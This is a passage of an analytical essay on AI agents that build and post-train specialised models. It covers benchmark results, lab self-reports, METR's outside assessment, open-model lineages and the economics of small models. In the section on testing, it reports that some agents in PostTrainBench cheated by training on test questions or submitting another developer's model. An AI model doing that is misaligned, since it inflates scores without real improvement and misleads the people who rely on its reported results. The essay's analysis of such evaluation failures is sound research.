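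The same procedure has been useful in very different fields. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design and compiler output among the procedure's uses, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. The method also works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

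Writing the evaluator can take much longer than running the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering which constraints they had left unstated and what scoring would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only after seeing the system's results from an earlier version of the request.

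### Agents that train language models

In two benchmarks, agents must deliver a trained model. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, an agent receives the description, data and scoring rule from one of 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor. The contests range from finding cancer in tissue samples to detecting whale calls. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later systems scored well enough to have earned a medal against the human entrants in up to 47% of the contests. The range of domains is impressive, but the contest organisers had already collected the data and decided what counted as a good answer.

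Rank and colleagues built a trial in which the agent must also find the data. The trial covers post-training, the further training that teaches a raw, pretrained language model to follow instructions. The agent receives one of four small raw models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and one of seven tests. It has ten hours, a single data-centre graphics chip and internet access, but no training data, starter code or recommended settings. It must hand in a version of the model that does as well as possible on the test. It may not train on the test questions or substitute another model.

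In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. It looked up a public collection of exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent switched to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and used the remaining time to train on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the run cost $4.62 in agent fees.

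The developers' own post-trained models averaged 51.1% across the tests. The best agent in the original trial, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, up from 7.5% for the raw models. However, Rank and colleagues found that the raw models could reach 18.1% without any training if the prompt included a few worked examples. The average gives more weight to tests on which the developers' post-training had gained less, using

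weight ∝ 1 / (developers' score − raw model's score).

With these weights, Opus 4.6's entire lead over simple prompting comes from function calling, where a model has to turn a request into an exact command for another program. On the other six tests combined, the models it trained did slightly worse than the prompted ones.

Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores from November for one of the four raw models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for Alibaba's official version.

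| Test | Prompted raw models | Opus 4.6, four models | Developers, four models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3-4B | Alibaba, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
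| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Weighted average | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

Sol closed 79% of the gap between the raw and official models, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6. Some of the difference may be because Qwen3-4B is easier to improve than the other three models, but much of it is probably real progress. Rank and colleagues had predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily, mostly by teaching models to answer in the right format, and that further gains would be harder.

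Even in the first trial, models that agents tuned for a single task sometimes beat the developers' own versions. On function calling, one agent's version of Gemma scored 89%, against 67% for Google's. An agent's version of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 91%, against 84% for the official one. The third win was small, with 33% against 31% for Gemma on the science questions, where guessing scores 25%. In November, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 also passed Alibaba's score on health advice, but Kimi K3's version for function calling scored zero.

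Google has to produce one Gemma that can chat, write code and handle many languages, while the agents train a separate copy for each test and can let its other abilities deteriorate. This should have given the agents a large advantage, but they still lost on most tests. However, they had only ten chip-hours, while official post-training can take thousands.

Each specialist was cheap to build, at most about $57. Preparing all 28 combinations of model and test with Opus 4.6 cost $600–750 in fees and up to $840 for chips. The cost per specialist is c, the cost of adapting a shared core to one more task, for a customer who already has a test. A customer without one would also have to pay for a test, which could easily cost more than everything else.

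### The laboratories' own measurements

AI companies have the most data about AI that builds AI, and they choose what to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats for each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Code that can be made 52 times faster was very inefficient to begin with, so a similar gain is unlikely on the heavily tuned code that trains a commercial model.

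Anthropic also reports an April 2026 trial on an open research problem, which was how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak model's own score and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed and ran all the experiments themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring. The agents also had something like ten times the researchers' working hours. Anthropic adds that the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, which is the sort of failure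 a customer would mind.

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, another self-reported measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index grades work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. This level accounted for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. None of the work was at AL5. Anthropic derived the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

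Claude's share of the work is also hard to convert into a speedup. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. But Claude assists with most of the remaining work too, so the actual speedup could be higher.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an outside estimate in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on well-defined tasks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers used mostly as an assistant. Lorica's *AI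 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. They can still see that METR was more critical of the company's surveys than the company had been. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

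OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model called Luna and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models doesn't mention this contribution.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents perform when nobody can supply a score. They found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each team's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that makes predictions from tables has drifted away from the data it was trained on, as could happen if a hospital changed its scanners. Each agent had a computer, web access, $3,000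 for its own model fees, further credit for graphics chips, and six days to write a paper good enough for the conference. Members of the original teams reviewed the results.

The agents handled the engineering better than the project's collaborators had predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to fix one bug in the surrounding software, and they extended the deadline and asked for more readable drafts.

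The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on drifting data discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper about why such a detector wouldn't work, and the reviewer objected that a few failed attempts don't prove that. The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents spent less than half of their fee budget. A generator that gives up this early might test six greenhouse controllers on a week of sensor records and tell the grower, without enough evidence, that no controller can save gas.

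Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. I don't think reviewer bias explains much, because the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper, and both broke the conference's page limit. A repeat of the drifting-data trial with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, though that agent did find a real dataset and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models, so the result may already be out of date.

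### The generator's jobs, one by one

The table lists the eight jobs of a generator in order. "Shown" means that at least one trial required a system to do the job without help, and the system did it well.

| Job | Verdict | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a request into a task with a score | Not shown | People chose the score in every trial that had one |
| Obtain data or build a practice environment | Partly shown | PostTrainBench agents found data online, but didn't have to collect any |
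| Choose a starting model and training method | Partly shown | Agents chose the method, but the organisers chose the model |
| Search with limited computing time | Shown, if a score exists | AlphaEvolve; Anthropic's speed test; function calling |
| Test the product on cases it can't exploit | Not shown | The organisers wrote the tests, and some agents gamed them |
| Make the product affordable to run | Partly shown | The models were small, but the agents didn't choose their size |
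| Revise the product in use | Not shown | The trials ended at delivery |
| Reuse what it learned in earlier domains | Partly shown | Disco57 and Disco103 worked in new games |

Marking searching as "shown" slightly overstates the agents' ability, because they often use their time poorly. Many of those in PostTrainBench stopped hours early. They also tried few training methods. Nearly all fine-tuned the model on examples and then adjusted the data, and only some of the Claude agents went on to try reinforcement learning.

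Data selection is less settled than the table suggests. School mathematics has plenty of public data, so finding it mostly takes searching and filtering. When the choice was more open, both of the rejected papers suffered from badly chosen data. Kirgis and colleagues mention that another group, AI Village, also found poor data choice to be a main cause of failure in an open-ended trial of post-training.

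Testing looks like the hardest of the eight to leave to a machine. Some agents in PostTrainBench raised their scores by training on the test questions or by submitting someone else's finished model. Rank and colleagues used another language model to detect this cheating, and gave any flagged run the raw model's score. Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest average score, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In each case the evaluation failed because the score rose without the model becoming more useful. If a hospital let a generator do this, it would get an X-ray reader that was perfect on the hospital's old films but unreliable on new patients.

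An independent AI tester might help. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate. The same reviewers still need to be tested on a mix of good and bad papers.

There has been more progress on carrying lessons from one job to the next. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a source of practice tasks in post-training, intended to build the skill into an agent's weights so that the agent brings it to each new job. It also describes DataMaster, a system that keeps a shared pool of useful data and a record of what earlier attempts found. Both concern the post-training of language models, so neither shows whether experience with mathematics would help an agent build a system for a greenhouse.

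### Known domains and new ones

Building a specialist in a known domain is different from building one in a new domain. In a known domain, people have already agreed on the task and how to test it, and have published data for it. For example, hundreds of engineers have tuned language models for school mathematics, and many of them have published their methods online. PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can repeat this kind of work quickly and cheaply. Agents are getting good at it, and that would be enough for many customers.

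In a new domain, the generator has to decide what to measure before it can improve anything. The two rejected papers come closest to testing this. Anthropic's project on weak supervision tests it partially, because the method was unknown but the floor and ceiling were fixed. The agents did worst where people had defined the least. I would give this pattern some weight, but not much, because an original research paper is harder to produce than a useful product. For example, a mediocre controller for a mushroom farm might still pay for itself.

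Anthropic answers that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so good judgement about goals may matter less than it seems. It also has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for the best in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between models is more informative, provided the Claude that judged them is reliable.

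In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded in its November findings that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own.

A more direct trial of a generator wouldn't be especially hard to run. Researchers could ask fifty small businesses to describe in one page something they would like automated, and have an independent expert in each field prepare a test that the agent never sees. The agent would have a fixed budget and could ask the customer questions. After six months, researchers could count how many of the products were still in use.

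## What developers and users deploy

Researchers chose the tasks and tests in the trials of AI agents, but companies and hobbyists decide which models to build on, sell and run, and many of their decisions are public. They mostly get specialised systems by adapting general ones, though the records are better evidence of which models people copy than of which models they use.

### Family trees of open models

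Hugging Face is a website where developers publish model weights for anyone to download. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model can label the result with the name of the original, its parent. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the labels and descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on the site and used the labels to draw family trees. They found about 191,000 recorded links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and some families spanned nearly 40 generations. The counts imply that about a fifth of the recorded fine-tunes started from another fine-tune.

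In 23% of parent-child pairs, the child had a different task label from its parent. Nearly all these changes fit a single order, which runs roughly from basic skills such as filling in missing words, through translation and writing, to classification. The true amount of specialisation could be much higher, because the labels are coarse. A model that drafts contracts and one that advises tomato growers both count as "text generation", so turning one into the other wouldn't count as a change.

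Child models also listed far fewer languages than their parent models, usually one or a handful, and most often English. Some may have lost the other languages through interference, or their developers may not have tested those languages. The child models' descriptions were about half as long, and software had written roughly 30% of them.

Many descendants aren't specialists. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, including 18 direct children. Five of those were fine-tunes, and the other 13 were quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

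A large share of models are derived from those of a few companies. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. The Qwen figure was 2.6 times Meta's, so Meta had about 58,000. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). Even Hugging Face's lower count seems to include 28,531 conversions to another file format, a figure from The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the same report.

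*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter count of the descendants of about 1,500 prominent language models, leaving out format conversions and anything with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of new descendants rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

Developers who publish their work therefore seem to prefer to adapt a common core rather than train their own, and they change cores quickly when a better one appears. But Qwen models do not all share a single core. Alibaba has released more than 460 models under the name, and models of different sizes have different weights.

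People did most of this adapting, so the family trees are evidence that a common core is valuable, but not that generators are. Coding agents have begun to use the site too. The AI Wire reports that Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 67.8% of agent traffic in April, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. These swings make the figures hard to interpret, and an agent that downloads a model may only be following a person's instructions.

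### Coding models that rejoined the general line

OpenAI made its recent coding models from its general ones. Codex-1, released in May 2025, was a version of o3 with further training in software engineering, and GPT-5-Codex, released that September, was based on GPT-5. OpenAI also introduced a separate model in January 2025 for operating a computer through its screen and mouse.

In March 2026, OpenAI brought both skills into its general line with GPT-5.4, which it describes as its first mainline reasoning model with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex and its first general-purpose model with a built-in ability to operate a computer. According to heise online's *GPT-5.4*, the model replaced GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark as the one OpenAI recommends to developers. The table gives some of OpenAI's own results, in per cent.

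| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.3-Codex (coding) | GPT-5.4 (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 55.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62.2 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Operating a desktop (OSWorld-Verified) | 47.3 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 65.8 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | 70.9 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| Financial analysis (FinanceAgent) | 59.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 |

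The combined model kept nearly all of the coding model's skill and was much better at professional tasks, but it was slightly worse at command-line work. It was also worse at financial analysis than the older general model, GPT-5.2. The coding model was less narrow than its name suggests, since it beat GPT-5.2 at web research and equalled it on professional tasks. Some of that advantage may have nothing to do with coding, because the coding model was newer than GPT-5.2.

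OpenAI quotes a customer that tried GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property tax and homeowners' association websites. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with about 73–79% for earlier models built for computer use. Companies choose which customers to quote, so this is weak evidence of a typical improvement. OpenAI has since kept computer use in its general models, and calls its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the world's best computer-use model.

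Ability was only one reason for the merger. OpenAI said the new name was partly meant to simplify the choice between models for people who use Codex. It still expected its quick "Instant" models and slower "Thinking" models to develop at different speeds. It also separates some products by who can use them. For cybersecurity, it added extra monitoring to GPT-5.4 and reserved some uses for trusted customers. Two customers may therefore see different abilities in the same general model, even though nobody trained a specialised one.

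Other companies have also brought specialised capabilities into their general models. In 2024 Google introduced LearnLM, a version of Gemini fine-tuned for teaching, and in May 2025 it announced that it had built LearnLM into Gemini 2.5. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 separately from its ordinary chat model in January 2025, then combined the two ways of answering in V3.1 that August. However, Google still maintains AlphaFold as a separate system.

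Alibaba, by contrast, went from combined models to separate ones. Its Qwen3 models of April 2025 could either answer at once or reason first. In July, the company began to train a separate model for each mode, saying that this gave better quality. Combining skills in one model evidently does not always improve it, at least for a given team at a given time.

In most of these cases, the specialised line was a temporary branch of a general one. DeepSeek similarly trains specialists and distils them into one model, but in these cases customers could buy the branch before it was merged. None of the merged lines started as a separately built specialist, so they don't show whether a company could merge that kind of system as easily.

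### The case for small models in agents

An AI agent may call a language model hundreds of times during one job, often for something as simple as turning a sentence into a command. Belcak and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models should handle most of these calls and large models the hardest requests. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends a similar division.

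Belcak's group estimates that running a model with 7 billion weights is 10–30 times cheaper than running one with 70–175 billion. They add that each call an agent makes to a large model uses only a narrow part of the model's ability. The surrounding software usually requires answers in one exact format, and developers can train a small model to produce it in a few hours.

They also describe how to replace the large model gradually:

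1. Record the agent's calls to the large model and its answers.
2. Remove private information, and collect roughly 10,000–100,000 examples.
3. Use software to group similar calls into tasks.
4. Pick a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the examples, or distil the large model into it.
5. Repeat as the work changes.

This is close to a generator, but it uses a log of past work instead of the customer's description. The log helps with two of a generator's hardest jobs, since it shows which tasks occur in practice and provides data for them. But it also contains the large model's mistakes. And because the log doesn't exist until the large model can do the work reasonably well, the procedure can make an existing service cheaper but can't provide one in a new domain.

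One paper estimated that small specialists could reliably handle about 60%, 40% and 70% of the model calls made by three open-source agents. These estimates are based on judgements about what the calls were for, and were not tested by replacing any of the models.

The share of calls moved to a small model can also be a poor guide to the saving. If every call costs the same and the small model is 20 times cheaper, moving 60% of the calls cuts the bill to 43% of what it was (0.4 + 0.6/20). If those calls are short and make up 20% of the original bill, the bill falls only to 81%.

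Belcak and colleagues take especially seriously the objection that a specialised model can lose its cost advantage when its hardware sits idle. A provider can keep a large model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a firm's private specialist may go unused most of the time. Suppose the specialist costs a twentieth as much per call when both are fully loaded. If its hardware is busy 3% of the time and the large model's 60%, the two cost the same per call. The group concedes that the answer depends on the case and that the question is still open.

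The researchers work for the chip maker NVIDIA, and their paper recommends several of the company's models and programs. NVIDIA sells chips for both data centres and personal computers, so it isn't obvious which outcome would benefit it more. The paper attributes the continued use of large models to past investment, unsuitable benchmarks and a lack of publicity for small models. It gives too little weight to the simpler explanation that many developers may have tried small models and found them less reliable.

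### Cheaper general models

General models have also been getting cheaper to use. OpenAI claims that its general model GPT-6.1 Sol performs nearly as well as Astra at about one-fifth of the cost. If that holds for a customer's task, a specialised model built to replace Astra would take much longer to recover its development cost.

Prices per token can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2. For a job with equal amounts of input and output, GPT-5.4 is cheaper if it needs more than 10% fewer tokens. OpenAI says it needs significantly fewer. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a similar finding from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that Astra costs about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding-agent tasks and scores two points higher.

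Better software can also make a general model cheaper to use with many narrow tools. Developers used to put the instructions for every tool into each request. GPT-5.4 can instead look up a tool's instructions when it needs them, which cut token use by 47% on 250 test tasks without reducing accuracy. Some of those tools can be specialised systems, so cheaper general models may help composite systems too.

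### Downloads and use

Small and often very narrow models get the most downloads. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, and models with more than 100 billion for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find similar sentences. In Laufer and colleagues' data from 2025, the most downloaded model was one that detects explicit images. Both are specialised systems that their makers fine-tuned from more general networks.

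Usage looks different when measured by text processed rather than by downloads. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to models run by many companies. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek had the largest share of tokens processed there among the leading open models in January 2026, at 31.1%, followed by Xiaomi with 27.2%. DeepSeek's most popular models have hundreds of billions of weights, while models with fewer than 10 billion account for about 75% of the Hugging Face downloads that Lambert and Brand track.

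Neither measure is a fair count of useful work. A company that tests its software 50 times a day may download the same model 18,250 times in a year, while a hospital that uses a model on 18,250 X-rays may download it only once. OpenRouter's figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so thousands of specialised models with a few customers each would not appear. The figures also omit models that companies run on their own machines.

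*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to separating general models from tuned ones, by dividing downloads according to how developers made each model. About 7% of downloads went to models that had been through at least two rounds of adaptation. But one round may only turn a raw language model into a general chat assistant, and two may still leave it fairly general. A useful split would be based on what each model does for its users, which download logs don't record.

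### Other reasons for choosing a model

Licences affect which models developers adapt. Hugging Face's August report attributes Qwen's popularity partly to a licence that allows almost any use, regular releases and a wide range of sizes. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them, mostly towards fewer restrictions and sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. A developer who respects the terms might choose a weaker model because its licence is more permissive.

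A hospital that can't let patients' records leave the building may run a small model on its own computers, even if a larger one elsewhere would be more accurate. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists lower cost and greater control among the reasons to choose open models, though the organisation exists to promote open software. Regulators usually approve medical software for a stated purpose, so a narrow product may reach hospitals sooner than a general one of equal ability.

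Habit probably explains some of the rest. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022, and none from 2026. Much software downloads a particular model automatically, and its owners have little reason to switch models while the software works.

The most profitable design is not necessarily the one that leads to AGI. A firm that sorts ten million invoices a month may be right to use a tiny model that can do nothing else, because it would gain little from a system that can take on unfamiliar work. Likewise, a general model may win customers because one subscription is easier to manage than twenty. Specialised models may be rare for small jobs mainly because people still have to build them, and a cheap, reliable tool that built them automatically would remove that obstacle.
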